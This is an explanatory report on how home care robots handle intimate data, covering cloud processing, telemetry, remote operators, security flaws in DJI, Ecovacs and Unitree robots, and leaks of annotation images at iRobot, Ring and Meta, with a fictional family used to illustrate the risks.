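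A robot maker can test whether reduced data still reveals what people look like by training a network to reconstruct the original images from it. The maker trains the network on pairs of original images and reduced data, then runs it on reduced data from people who were not in the training set. If the reconstructed images resemble those people, the reduction left too much information in. A failed reconstruction is weaker evidence that the data is safe, since a better network may later succeed on data that somebody kept.

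### Which robots can work without the cloud

As of late 2026, the software that moves a robot's arms and hands can run on the robot itself. But software that plans long tasks often runs on a company's servers, and so does much speech recognition.

Google DeepMind offers models that run on the robot and models that run remotely. The model in *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* runs on the robot, and a developer can adapt it to a new robot with fewer than 200 examples. Only selected testers have access to it. It takes in images and text but no sound, so a robot using it needs another program to turn speech into text.

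The same family includes a planning model, ER 2. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026), ER 2 breaks a chore into steps and passes them to a second model, which converts them into motor commands. ER 2 tracks progress through the robot's camera footage and can use cloud services such as Google Search. iClarified's *Google DeepMind Launches Gemini Robotics ER 2 With Multi-Robot Collaboration* (2026) reports that developers get ER 2 through the Gemini API. That API connects to Google's servers, so a robot could compute every movement on board and still send video of the bathroom to a data centre for ER 2 to check whether the wash is finished.

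*Google's new robotics AI can run without the cloud*, a news report on the 2025 on-device model, suggests that the model could manage a simple action such as tying a shoe, but that making a sandwich would probably take a more powerful one. Washing a person has at least as many steps as making a sandwich, so it may also need a more powerful model. A maker might get round this by programming a fixed order of soaping, rinsing and drying, but the robot would then cope badly when the person being washed wants her face done first.

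Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 in November. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents it as the company's most capable model for turning vision and language into action. In the July model family, the on-device model was a separate product from the main one, so a household can't tell from the name "Gemini Robotics" in a robot maker's advertising whether images stay on the robot or are sent elsewhere.

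Other makers also run their models on board. Figure, a Californian humanoid robot company, said in February 2025 that its Helix model runs entirely on computers inside the robot, and 1X said in June 2025 that its Redwood model ran on NEO's processor. A company can still collect recordings from a robot that is controlled on board. When Figure introduced its Figure 03 robot in October 2025, it advertised a 10-gigabit-a-second wireless link through which its fleet could upload terabytes of data. At that speed, uploading the uncompressed recording of Ruth's bath would take about 80 seconds.

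### What leaves the robot anyway

Telemetry is the least noticeable data flow. Manufacturers want data on battery charge, motor temperatures, error codes and how long each task took, and they need some of it to keep the robot safe. The log from Ruth's robot includes every toilet visit, so it is more sensitive than a robot vacuum's.

Owners can find it hard to switch telemetry off. In 2025 an engineer, Harishankar Narayanan, monitored the network traffic of his iLife vacuum and found that it was constantly sending logs to distant servers. He blocked the address that received the logs but left the one for updates open. By his account, the vacuum worked for a few days and then would not start. A service centre got it working, but it failed again at his home. When he took it apart, he found a record of a remote command that had disabled it. A single vacuum is weak evidence about care robots,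 but if Ruth's robot shut down in the same way, she would have no help getting to the toilet.

Clips of failures reveal the most about the person being washed, because they show the person slipping, crying out or fighting off the flannel. Engineers have good reasons to want these clips, including training the next version of the robot. But to send video from just before a failure, the robot has to keep the last half minute of footage at all times, so it can't keep a promise to delete everything immediately.

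Speech does not have to leave the robot to be transcribed. Li and colleagues transcribed their interviews with a copy of the Whisper speech model running locally, although at least two of the researchers then corrected each transcript by hand. Mumbled words over running water would be harder to transcribe. Many makers will prefer a larger model on a server, and a request for help from a remote operator gives another person access to the cameras.

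Software updates can change where a device processes data after the sale. Some Echo speakers in the United States used to let owners have speech turned into text on the device, so that Amazon received only the text. Amazon withdrew the option on 28 March 2025, saying its new AI features relied on processing in the cloud. Speakers bought with the option then began sending recordings. Refusing updates is a poor defence because updates also fix security holes.

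Once a recording has left the robot, deleting it in the app may remove only one copy. Schneier (2024) noted in *Deebot Robot Vacuums Are Using Photos and Audio to Train Their AI* that Ecovacs's privacy policy allowed the vacuum maker to keep voice recordings, photos and videos after users had deleted them.

### What "encrypted" means

Encryption in transit protects data on its way between two computers. If Ruth's robot sends an image to its maker this way, the neighbours and the internet provider can't read it, but the maker can. Encryption at rest protects stored data, for instance from a thief who steals a disk, but the company that holds the key can still open the files.

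With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the recipient have the key. If the robot encrypted an image so that only Anna's phone could open it, the maker could transmit and store the image but not see it. The maker's servers could not analyse it either, so any analysis would have to happen on the robot, the phone or another device in the house. Apple's HomeKit Secure Video works roughly this way. A hub in the home analyses security camera footage and encrypts it before sending it to Apple's servers.

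Kohler advertised its Dekoda toilet camera, which points into the bowl, as end-to-end encrypted. PetaPixel's *Kohler’s ‘End-to-End Encrypted’ Smart Toilet Camera Isn’t Actually Very Private* (2025) reports that an engineer showed it was not, and 404 Media's *Kohler's Smart Toilet Camera Not Actually End-to-End Encrypted* names him as Simon Fondrie-Teitler. Kohler told him that data travels encrypted to its own systems, "where it is decrypted and processed to provide our service", so the company counted itself as one of the two ends. It added that encryption, technical safeguards and internal rules keep identifiable images away from its employees. That may be true, but users have to trust Kohler to keep that promise, and end-to-end encryption is supposed to make such trust unnecessary.

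flyingpenguin's blog post *Bottom Line on Kohler Toilet E2EE Claims* disputes the criticism, arguing that "end-to-end encryption" never had one agreed meaning and that Fondrie-Teitler measured Kohler against his own standard. Companies have stretched the term, but a person deciding whether to put a camera in the toilet will reasonably take it to mean that the company can't see the data, and on that reading the advertisement was wrong. The news reports collected in OECD's *Kohler Smart Toilet's AI Health Analysis Raises Privacy Concerns* (2025) describe the misleading claim and the privacy risk, but none reports a leak.

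### Checking that the data never leaves the robot

If a salesman tells Anna that the data never leaves the robot, she should ask which data he means. He may mean only video, while the robot sends out joint positions, the task log and clips of failures every night. A more believable statement would list what the robot sends, to whom and when, and what happens if the family refuses.

Someone with a care robot at home can partly check what it sends away. Many internet routers show how much each device uploads, though not the contents of encrypted traffic. An upload of 700 MB in the hours after a bath is almost certainly video, while a few kilobytes is probably a log. Amounts in between are harder to interpret. For example, 7.3 MB could be the joint positions from one bath or about 36 photographs of 200 kB each. The total should cover at least a week, because the robot may save its uploads for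 a quiet night.

Anna can also disconnect the robot from the internet, with the aide standing by, and see which tasks still work. If it can no longer understand speech, the speech was going to a server. She should then reconnect it and look for a sudden upload of the data it stored. Neither test works if the robot has its own mobile connection, which bypasses the router.

Further checks require opening the robot. A laboratory with the maker's cooperation can read the traffic before the robot encrypts it, search the storage for frames that should have been deleted, and trigger a fall or a crash to see what the robot saves. Without cooperation, researchers can take a robot apart, as Narayanan did with his vacuum, but this is slow and they may miss a function that the maker can switch on remotely. Either way, the findings apply only to the software version they tested. A useful certificate would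 name that version, and the robot's screen would show Anna whether the robot is still running it.

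## Live access to the robot's cameras by operators and intruders

Even if a robot does all its computing on board, people elsewhere may be able to see through its cameras. When the robot can't do a task, a remote operator, who often works for its maker, may take control of its arms and watch the live video. This is called teleoperation. An intruder who breaks into the robot or the maker's servers may get the same view.

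Robots will probably need operators for a while yet. *Who's Holding the Controller?* (Token Runner, 2026) reports that the humanoid maker Figure tested its robot in 30 homes it had never entered, and that a new form of pretraining raised the success rate from 9 to 56 per cent. That is fast progress, but a robot that fails nearly half the time can't be relied on to help someone use the toilet. Families won't learn much from advertising about whether a robot needs an operator. Token Runner also checked ten videos from six robot makers. Three, all Figure's, stated that the robot was working by itself, and five gave no indication either way.

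### A session from request to log-off

1X, the maker of NEO, calls its operators Experts. According to *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), an owner can schedule an Expert to guide NEO through a chore it can't yet do. The owner uses an app to set the hours when an operator may connect and to list the tasks. The Jerusalem Post reports that the owner can block any control she has not approved.

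At the agreed time, a 1X operator sees the robot's view through a Quest 3, Meta's virtual reality headset, and uses two hand controllers. 1X's product page, *NEO*, lists two wide-angle cameras, four microphones, and Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and 5G connections. Because the robot can connect by 5G, a family can't rely on its router to show every session.

Joanna Stern of *The Wall Street Journal* tried 1X's NEO in October 2025, and the robot did nothing autonomously during the demonstration (Road to VR, *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*). Stern wrote that it nearly fell over while closing a dishwasher and took two minutes to fold a shirt (quoted in Daring Fireball, *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo, a Humanoid ‘Robot’ Housekeeper*, 2025). Her operator was in another room of the same building, so a session from another city may be slower. Bernt Børnich, who runs 1X,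 told another reviewer that everything labelled as AI in the launch video was fully autonomous, and that he hoped to ship a mostly autonomous robot in 2026. The test is now more than a year old, and NEO has probably improved.

The rings on NEO's ears show its status, such as battery level and attention, but 1X's product page does not list a signal that an operator is connected. It is also unclear what the operator hears. The robot directory Robots in Life lists a feature that masks personal conversations, but the product page does not mention one.

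The live view ends when the operator logs off, but a recording may remain. According to Stern's video, footage of operators at work goes into training the robot's AI. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025) quotes 1X's assurance that owners can opt out of helping to improve NEO. That assurance covers training but leaves open whether 1X would still record a session for another reason, such as dealing with a complaint.

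Owners can also look through the robot's cameras. According to the product page, they can pilot NEO from anywhere in the world with a phone and a headset. Anyone who has Anna's login could presumably do the same.

### The promises and the contract

1X has promised that owners approve operators' access, that software can blur people, and that owners can mark rooms as no-go zones, but these promises are hard to find in the contract. 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) do not mention operators, and they require the buyer to accept separate Terms of Sale, which 1X presents at purchase. 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025) covers website visits, accounts and payments, but does not mention video from the robot or the people who watch it.

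Anna should check the Terms of Sale before she pays for NEO to see who may connect to it, what they may record and whether 1X can change the rules later. She can cancel the pre-order and get her $200 back until 14 days after 1X invites her to buy. A care agency could not use the pre-order terms to supply its clients, because those terms limit NEO to the buyer's own domestic use and forbid passing it on.

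Press accounts of 1X's promises also differ in ways that would matter in a bathroom. The Robot Report describes no-go zones as places the robot never enters, while Ynetnews' *NEO* describes them as places it may not enter under remote control. If Ynetnews is right, NEO could help Ruth in a no-go bathroom by itself, but nobody could take over if it got stuck while holding her. Ynetnews also writes that 1X will blur the faces of people who don't want to appear, while The Jerusalem Post says it will blur whole figures.

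Owner approval doesn't ensure Ruth's consent, because Anna owns the robot and Ruth is the one being washed. Børnich told the *Journal* that people who buy NEO in 2026 do so "because you're okay with that social contract", by which he meant giving 1X data to improve the robot, but Ruth won't have bought one. Experts also connect at scheduled times, while Ruth may need the toilet at any time. Anna could approve each session by phone, which means waking at three in the morning while Ruth waits, or she could give permission for the whole night, which makes the approval nearly meaningless.

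### A cleaning service that always records

Tau Robotics, a San Francisco start-up, sells house cleaning by a teleoperated humanoid robot for $30 an hour. The service, described in KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city*, opened to the public in late July 2026 and is available by invitation. Staff bring the robot to the home, and a trained operator elsewhere controls it together with AI software. Tau discloses this in its terms, quoted in The Gadgeteer's *Tau's $30 Robot Cleaner Signs Away Your Home Footage* (2026): "A person is controlling it."

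Each visit has one operator, who sees live video from cameras on the robot's head and both wrists. Customers can't opt out of recording, and Tau does not blur faces. Supervisors and support staff can open the footage after a complaint or a safety problem, and so can the engineering team and the contractors who store and process it. Tau trains its models on the footage, and keeps it indefinitely unless the customer asks Tau to delete it. PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco* reports that the terms give Tau a perpetual, worldwide licence to use the footage.

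Tau has disabled the robot's microphones, so the operator can talk to the customer but can't hear her. The robot stays out of bedrooms and bathrooms unless the customer chose them when booking, and she can mark other rooms or objects as off-limits. Tau gives the operator these exclusions as instructions before the visit. KTVU describes no software lock that enforces them, so compliance seems to depend on the operator.

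Tau's arrangement is fair for cleaning a kitchen, provided the customer reads the terms, and a customer who dislikes it can go out for an hour. Tau doesn't offer personal care, and its terms exclude biohazards, which would probably cover a soiled pad. But a care company that copied the arrangement would have trouble with the microphones as well as the cameras. Switching off the microphones keeps a kitchen conversation private, but during a wash it would prevent the operator from hearing Ruth ask her to stop.

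### How much an operator needs to see

An operator in a headset feels very little of what the robot touches. Road to VR compares operating the NEO robot with pouring wine when both hands are numb. Filtering the camera picture therefore removes most of the information the operator has left.

An operator can guide a robot through kitchen work with people blurred in the video, but needs to see a person's body to help wash them. If software blurs the whole body, the operator can't tell soapy skin from rinsed skin or see a sore that the flannel should avoid. Merritt (2026) reported in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* that even cleaning the bathroom, which doesn't involve washing anyone, would require a 1X employee with access to the body and cameras of its NEO robot.

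In 2015, Daniel Butler and colleagues at the University of Washington studied the trade-off between protecting privacy and giving remote operators enough visual detail to work. They ran two surveys on what people would want hidden from an operator, then an experiment in which operators did a task while different filters altered the video. People wanted protection and preferred some filters to others. The team identified a filter that protected privacy reasonably well and still let operators do the experiment's task. The result is encouraging for household chores, but it doesn't transfer easily to handling a wet, moving person whom a mistake can hurt. Later experiments, such as one by Jeffrey Klow and colleagues in 2017, had people steer a robot around, which needs even less detail than handling objects.

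Nurses cover the patient with a towel and expose only the part they are washing, and software might imitate this. A robot could track Ruth's body and send the operator a clear picture of her left forearm, with a plain grey shape in place of the rest. The operator could also get readings from the touch sensors to replace some of the missing detail.

The mask would have to be extremely reliable. A 20-minute wash at 30 frames a second produces 36,000 frames. If the software masks 99.9 per cent of them correctly, 36 frames still show what it should have hidden. Those failures would probably cluster when Ruth twists or raises her arms and the software loses track of her, which may well be when she is struggling. It would be safer to send no picture whenever the software is unsure. The operator could then lose sight of Ruth while she is struggling, so the robot would have to be able to hold still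 and support her by itself.

The robot should also mask the picture before sending it, so that an intruder on the company's server gets only the masked version.

### Making a remote operator more acceptable

A commentary in The Robot Report argues that 1X should embrace teleoperation, with workers miles away running humanoids in homes, hotels and eldercare facilities, though its author concedes the privacy problem. Still, the Marquis couple in New Hampshire could not find enough home care workers, and for a family like theirs a remote carer may be the only one available. Several safeguards could make remote care easier to accept.

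The least intrusive help comes from someone already in the house. If the robot stops halfway through a wash, Ruth's aide can finish by hand or steer the robot from beside the basin, and no new person sees Ruth. But Anna wants the robot mainly for after the aide has gone home, and Ruth would be worse off alone at night with a stalled robot than with a stranger looking through its camera. So it makes sense for the robot to call someone in the house first, then a relative or neighbour who can get there, and a remote operator last.

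A large company could let Ruth choose the operator's sex at little cost. Many people want a woman, or a man, to wash them. A small care agency with two staff on shift often can't arrange this, but a company with operators in several cities could. Ruth can't see who is operating the robot, so she would have to trust the company to keep its promise. The promise would also need to cover any supervisor who watches.

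A coloured light on the robot could show that somebody is connected, but Ruth is unlikely to remember what it means, so a voice would work better. Stern's operator gave a spoken introduction, as a care worker does on entering a room. An operator could also give a name, explain what the robot is about to do and wait for an answer. Ruth might find a human voice from a machine confusing, so it would be worth testing this with people who have dementia before relying on it.

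A session log would let Anna check afterwards who watched, when the session began and ended, why it started and whether the company kept a recording. It should also name any engineers who open that recording later. The log can't stop misuse as it happens, but staff would take a bigger risk by watching without a reason, provided the people it records can't edit it. It would also show Ruth's difficult nights, so it needs protecting like a care record.

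The most demanding safeguard is to treat operators as care staff. In England, helping an adult to wash because of age, illness or disability is a regulated activity, and anyone on the official barred list commits an offence by doing it. Parliament had carers in the same room in mind. It seems right to apply the same rule to someone who washes a person by controlling a robot remotely, but it is doubtful that the rule reaches operators in other countries. A maker could close much of this gap by contract, requiring vetting, training in how to respond to a refusal, and strict confidentiality. The room where operators work also needs rules, because software can't stop someone from photographing a screen with a phone.

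These measures all assume that the company knows who is connected. In several cases it has not.

### One owner's login and 7,000 vacuums

In early 2026 Sammy Azdoufal, a Spanish software engineer, wanted to use a PlayStation 5 controller to drive his new Romo, a robot vacuum made by the Chinese drone company DJI. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers and to write his own app. According to Fortune (2026), the app used a security token meant to prove that he owned his particular vacuum. DJI's servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 Romos in 24 countries.

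He could open live video from strangers' homes, listen through the microphones and compile floor plans. TechRadar reports that he could also see the robots' internet addresses, which give a rough location. He went to The Verge, a technology news site, which contacted DJI and published the story in February.

Even without video, the robots exposed a lot of information. Briefly's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*, a summary of The Verge's article, describes a live test in which 6,700 robots sent more than 100,000 messages in nine minutes. The messages included each robot's serial number, the room it was cleaning and the obstacles it had met. Similar messages from Ruth's robot would reveal each toilet visit as it happened.

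A server that receives a request must check whether it comes from a genuine customer and whether that customer may use this particular robot. DroneXL (2026) reports that the system passing messages between the robots and DJI's cloud did the first check but had no proper control for the second, so a genuine customer could get access to other customers' robots. Encryption in transit doesn't prevent this, because the server itself delivers the data to the wrong person.

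Accounts differ on when, and how completely, DJI fixed the flaw. DJI maintained that it had done so before the story came out, according to Particle.news' *DJI Patches Flaw After Researcher Accesses Thousands of Romo Robot Vacuums*, and Azdoufal found his access blocked by 24 February. When TechRadar covered the story, it reported that DJI was still patching. Barrientos, in *How a Software Engineer Gained Control of 7,000 Robot Vacuums*, wrote that some weaknesses, including undisclosed ones, remained after several patches. According to The Verge, one remaining problem let an owner view his own robot's video without entering the PIN that protects it. In March, DroneDJ's *DJI fixes ROMO security bug that exposed thousands of homes* (2026) reported that DJI had promised Azdoufal a $30,000 reward.

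Azdoufal reported the flaw instead of using it. Someone else could have found it earlier and kept quiet, and the owners would have had no way to notice. The best evidence of earlier access would be in DJI's server records, if they go back far enough. The case also shows that an intruder needs less skill than before, since Azdoufal set out to play with a game controller and an AI assistant did much of the programming.

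### Break-ins through the account and the machine

The DJI flaw was on the company's servers, so it exposed thousands of homes at once, but intruders have also gained access to robots one home at a time. In May 2024 they took over Ecovacs Deebot X2 vacuums in several American cities and shouted racist abuse through the speakers, the Australian Broadcasting Corporation reported that October. One owner, the Minnesota lawyer Daniel Swenson, was almost relieved that they had been loud, because they could have watched his family silently. The vacuum was on the same floor as a bathroom his children used.

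Ecovacs blamed the intrusions on passwords that owners had reused and criminals had stolen from other services. That may explain how the intruders logged in, but a PIN was also supposed to protect the video, and researchers had already shown that it was easy to bypass. Dennis Giese and Braelynn Luedtke had also found that someone nearby could take control of Ecovacs robots over Bluetooth.

In 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published a flaw that let someone within Bluetooth range take full control of several models made by Unitree, a Chinese maker of robot dogs and humanoids. The affected models included its G1 and H1 humanoids, and one compromised robot could then attack others near it. Separately, the security company Alias Robotics found that a G1 sent status data to remote servers every five minutes without telling its user. Unitree responded that it had completed most of the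 fixes. In a block of flats or a care home, several robots may be within radio range of each other and of the car park, so an attack of this kind could spread well beyond one household.

### Locks for a robot that sees people undressed

To fix DJI's mistake, the server should check on every request whether the account may perform that action on that robot at that time. Permission to read the battery level should not include access to the camera, and an operator's permission should expire when the session ends. The same check should apply to the manufacturer's own engineers. A tester with two robots and two accounts can easily find out whether one account can reach the other's robot, and bulk buyers of care robots could ask for the result. EU product security rules are making protection against unauthorised access a legal requirement for connected products.

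A single check on a server is a single point of failure. A care robot could also run its own check and refuse to send live video without permission from a device in the home, such as a button in the hall or Anna's phone. An error on the server would then expose far less. According to The Jerusalem Post, Børnich himself accepts that some risk of a breach always remains, which is a good reason to have a check that the company doesn't control.

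Intruders can disable some of the signals that warn people a camera is on. Some Ecovacs models played a spoken notice while the camera was on, but an intruder who controlled the robot could delete the sound file. Older Apple laptops had a green light beside the camera that was supposed to come on whenever the camera did. In 2013 Matthew Brocker and Stephen Checkoway of Johns Hopkins University showed that new software in the camera could keep the light off while the camera ran. A light that shares the camera's power supply is much harder to disable, because the camera can't run unless current also flows to the light.

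A physical shutter over the cameras protects Ruth even if nobody is looking, whereas an indicator light works only if someone sees and understands it. If the robot washes her for 20 minutes a day and helps her with six 10-minute toilet visits, it needs its cameras for 80 of the day's 1,440 minutes. The shutter could stay closed for the other 94 per cent of the day, with radar or a mattress sensor to detect falls. An intruder could open a shutter driven by a software-controlled motor, so someone would have to open it by hand, or a mechanical link would have to open it only when Ruth takes hold of a rail. At night, a rail she can reach is probably better.

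The shutter doesn't protect the person during the remaining 80 minutes, when the pictures are most intimate. If the robot can do the whole wash on its own computer, it could have a switch that cuts power to its Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and mobile radios until the wash is over. Neither a stranger nor a 1X Expert could then watch live. The robot also couldn't use those radios to call for help, so it would need a separate alarm that can only send a distress signal.

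## How recordings are stored, labelled by people and used for training

After a remote operator logs off, the maker may keep a recording of what the operator saw. A robot that works by itself can also produce recordings if it uploads its camera footage. Makers use this material to train the next version of the robot's AI. Some kinds of training need people to label the images first, for example by drawing an outline round every towel, which the industry calls annotation. An annotator in another country may see Ruth at the basin weeks after the wash, and can look for longer than an operator who is busy steering.

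The best-documented case involves iRobot, the American company behind the Roomba robot vacuum.

### Fifteen images from test vacuums

In 2020 iRobot was preparing the Roomba J7 series, which uses a front-facing camera to recognise objects on the floor. To train the software on what socks and cables look like in real homes, iRobot put development versions in the homes of employees and outside testers. The vacuums recorded as they cleaned. iRobot sent images to Scale AI, a San Francisco company that hires contract workers in many countries to label data, and workers in Venezuela marked the objects in them. Some of the images showed people with their faces visible.

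The workers shared at least 15 of the images in social media groups where they talked about their jobs, according to MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023). One showed a woman sitting on the toilet, and another showed a child. PetaPixel's *Robot Vacuum Took Photo of Woman on Toilet* (2022) adds that the groups were private and hosted on Facebook and the chat app Discord. Someone gave screenshots to MIT Technology Review, which first reported the story in December 2022.

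The workers did not have to break into any system, because they needed to see the images to do their jobs. The images may have spread further than is known, and MIT Technology Review's interviews with annotators suggest that these 15 were probably not the only ones leaked.

iRobot could probably have avoided this fairly cheaply. The workers were labelling household objects, so software could have blanked out most of the people first without spoiling the labels. That won't work for a bathing robot. To teach software to recognise soapy skin, someone has to outline the soap on pictures of skin, as people did for Cornell's RABBIT. Suppose a maker takes one frame a second from Ruth's 20-minute wash. That makes 1,200 pictures, and if each worker labels 100 of them, 12 strangers see her undressed.

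iRobot also had an unusually good reputation for privacy. Mozilla Foundation's *iRobot Roombas* recalls that the company appeared year after year on Mozilla's list of recommended products. A security firm that Mozilla hired in 2022 tested a Roomba i3 and found no problems of any kind. The test may have been perfectly sound, but testing a vacuum can't reveal what happens on a contractor's screen in Venezuela. A family choosing a care robot should therefore ask about the labelling as well as the security rating.

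### What the testers had signed

iRobot replied that every image came with a consent agreement. Colin Angle, then its chief executive, stressed that the people in the images were "paid data collectors and employees" and not customers, and that the company needed such images to train its software. iRobot would not show journalists the agreements, but about half a dozen testers shared theirs.

Testers agreed to let iRobot use their video, images and audio for a list of purposes, among them "internal training, including machine learning and object detection". None of the agreements that testers shared mentioned that other people would look at the images and label them, though iRobot did promise in them to vet its outside suppliers and bind them to confidentiality. iRobot's spokesman, James Baussmann, said that tests meant to produce images for annotation had their own specific terms, and that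 the company couldn't be sure the testers who complained had taken part in the project concerned.

Testers who knew how engineers train image recognition might have guessed that people would see the pictures. Igor, a tester who works in IT for a bank, guessed this and thought iRobot had handled the disclosure responsibly. Others had assumed that staff would look only when something went wrong. Several Americans did not know that their data would leave the country. The agreement warned testers outside the United States about foreign servers, but gave no such warning to those inside it.

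Nearly a dozen testers came forward and rejected the distinction between themselves and customers. They had received gift cards worth $30 to $120 for weeks of regular vacuuming, and at least one later bought the product. Even Igor objected that a contractor could export the images. iRobot said it had notified the people who appeared in the 15 images. It did not answer when asked whether it would notify anyone else, and the testers who complained had heard nothing.

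iRobot's distinction does have some weight, since no evidence has emerged that images from vacuums it had sold went to the labellers. It offers little comfort to care robot users, though, because the first people to get a new machine are usually testers. Hello Robot's home pilots work that way. iRobot's agreement also encouraged testers to clear sensitive things, including children, out of any space where the robot operated. Ruth can't leave the room while her robot washes her. And in each home a single tester signed for everyone who lived there, which is a harder problem when one of them has dementia.

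### Ring employees and their customers' bedrooms

Ring sells home security cameras and doorbells, and Amazon bought it in February 2018. In its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2023), the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, alleged that Ring's own staff and contractors watched customers' recordings. Ring settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

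According to the complaint, before September 2017 every Ring employee and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine could open every customer's videos, whether or not their job required it. Until that July they could also download the videos freely. Some of these workers labelled people and objects in the videos to train Ring's algorithms. Customers had accepted terms that mentioned "product improvement and development" in the middle of dense legal text, but not that staff would watch their videos.

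Between June and August 2017, one Ring employee viewed thousands of recordings belonging to at least 81 women. He looked for cameras with names such as "Master Bedroom" and "Master Bathroom". A colleague noticed and reported him, but her supervisor at first told her it was "normal" for an engineer to view so many accounts. In May 2018, another employee gave a customer's ex-husband information about her recordings. Ring kept no adequate record of who opened which recordings, so it could not tell how many similar cases it had missed.

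The court approved a settlement in June 2023. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2023) gave Ring 30 days to delete the recordings that staff had reviewed and annotated before March 2018, and 90 days to delete the face data from that period and any models or algorithms developed from the recordings. Ring also had to pay $5.8 million, and the FTC has since sent customers more than $5.6 million in refunds.

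Ring must also run a privacy programme, with outside assessments, for 20 years. It has to log each time an employee or contractor opens a recording, train the people who do so and check every year that they still need access. Employees may review recordings only for listed reasons, such as a legal requirement, an investigation of suspected crime, the prevention of harm, or a customer's express consent. Ticking a box to accept general terms doesn't count as consent. If Ring aims a product at older or terminally ill people, its disclosures must be clear to ordinary members of that group.

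These terms would be a good starting point for care robots, but they have two gaps. Consent has to come from the account holder or someone they have authorised, which in Ruth's home means Anna. The exception for preventing harm is reasonable for a doorbell, but for a care robot it could cover almost any recording of a frail person being washed. The order binds only Ring, so these rules would apply to a robot maker only if it adopted them voluntarily or a regulator imposed them.

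### Footage from Meta's smart glasses

Meta's Ray-Ban glasses have a camera, microphones and an AI assistant that answers questions about what the wearer sees. In February 2026 two Swedish newspapers, Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten, reported that workers in Kenya were labelling footage from the glasses for Sama, an outsourcing company under contract to Meta. Gioino (2026), in *Meta promised it wouldn’t spy on you with its AI smart glasses*, reports that the workers saw people undressing and using the toilet, as well as bank cards and financial documents. "We see everything, from living rooms to naked bodies," one of them said. In one case, glasses left on a bedside table recorded the wearer's partner without the partner's consent.

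Meta confirmed that contractors sometimes review what people share with Meta AI, and said that it filters the data first to protect privacy. Some workers reported seeing identifiable faces, which casts doubt on the filtering. Customers sued Meta in March. Hong (2026) reports in *‘Feeding the beast’* that an amended complaint of 31 August added people whom the glasses had filmed without their knowledge. Meta disputes the allegations.

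Accounts differ on what wearers had agreed to. Gioino writes that the footage came from people who had opted in to sharing data for AI training. The Decoder points out that the assistant automatically processes speech, images and sometimes video, that Meta can share this data with third parties, and that users can't turn the processing off. Some wearers didn't know they were sending anything. UploadVR explains that the glasses can mishear ordinary talk as "Hey Meta" and take a picture. A care robot that starts recording when it hears its name would have the same weakness, and running water in a bathroom could make mishearing more likely.

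Meta then ended its contract with Sama, and 1,108 workers got six days' notice, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract*. iRobot had likewise ended its contract with Scale AI soon after journalists asked about the images. Cancelling a contract doesn't recover any pictures workers have copied. It may also discourage annotators elsewhere from speaking out, and in both cases the public found out only because annotators, or people who knew them, showed or told journalists what they had seen.

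### Why makers want recordings from homes

Homes differ in lighting, furniture and clutter, so a robot trained only in a laboratory works badly in them. Recordings of a remote operator are especially useful for training because they already contain labels. At each instant the system stores the camera images and how the operator moved the robot's hands, and the software learns to predict the movement from the images. People may still have to mark where a task starts and whether it succeeded, but they don't need to draw outlines on the images.

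Bernt Børnich, who runs 1X, told The Jerusalem Post that the company can't improve NEO without its customers' data. Other material can replace some of this data. 1X (2026) announced in January that its latest model trains on internet video and then, in a smaller stage, on robot data. But the internet has plenty of video of people loading dishwashers and very little of anyone washing a frail older person after an accident. Carnegie Mellon's bathing recordings leave out the chest and pelvis. So makers will probably want home recordings most for the tasks that families are least willing to share.

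If nobody receiving care contributes recordings, robots will learn to wash people from recordings of healthy volunteers in their twenties, and people like Ruth will get clumsier care. It seems better to recruit and pay people to be recorded, and explain to them who will look at the images, than to collect recordings from whoever owns the robot.

Software can also do more of the labelling. In 2023 Alexander Kirillov and colleagues at Meta released 11 million images with 1.1 billion outlines of objects. Software drew more than 99 per cent of the outlines without human help, though people drew the early ones and checked samples at the end. A maker that used such tools for bathing images might cut the number of people who see the images from dozens to a few trained employees.

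### What makers say they do with the data

Published terms are hard to compare because each maker describes something different.

1X lets owners opt out of training and promises not to sell data from household tasks or build profiles from it, according to answers that TechRadar quotes. By default, 1X can use the recordings until someone finds the setting and changes it. It would be useful to know whether opting out also covers recordings that 1X has already used.

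1X's privacy policy does not cover the robot's video, and it sets no fixed retention period for the website and account data it does cover. How long 1X keeps that data depends on several criteria, including its business interest in keeping it. If 1X applied the same wording to bathroom video, the person recorded would have no date by which the recording had to be deleted.

Tau Robotics has clearer but more demanding terms for its remotely operated cleaner. It keeps training footage until the customer requests deletion. Ecovacs may keep recordings even after a user deletes them.

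The Chinese humanoid maker AgiBot uses personal data to improve its products and develop new ones, according to its *LinkSoul Platform Privacy Policy*, which covers an online platform and not a home robot. Its legal grounds are its contract with the user and its "legitimate interests", neither of which requires consent. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Privacy Notice* covers one machine, the robot dog Spot, and describes the performance data that customers may send so that the company can find and fix problems. Spot mostly works on industrial sites, but a similar notice for a bathing robot would be more useful to a family than a policy about website cookies.

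A notice for Ruth's robot should cover recordings of intimate care separately from everything else. It should give a retention period in days and name the labelling companies and the countries where their staff work. Training should be off until someone turns it on.

### Deleting a recording

One tap on "delete" in an app may leave several copies behind.

| Where the copy is | Who has to delete it | Why it may survive |
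|---|---|---|
| The robot's own storage | The owner, by resetting it | A reset may leave traces that a specialist can recover |
| The maker's servers | The maker | Its terms may let it keep the recording |
| Backups | The maker or its cloud company | Old backups last until their schedule ends |
| Training datasets | The maker's engineers | They may have copied and renamed the file |
| The labelling company | That company, when the maker tells it to | Workers may have taken screenshots |
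| A trained model | The maker, by retraining it | The model contains no separate file to remove |

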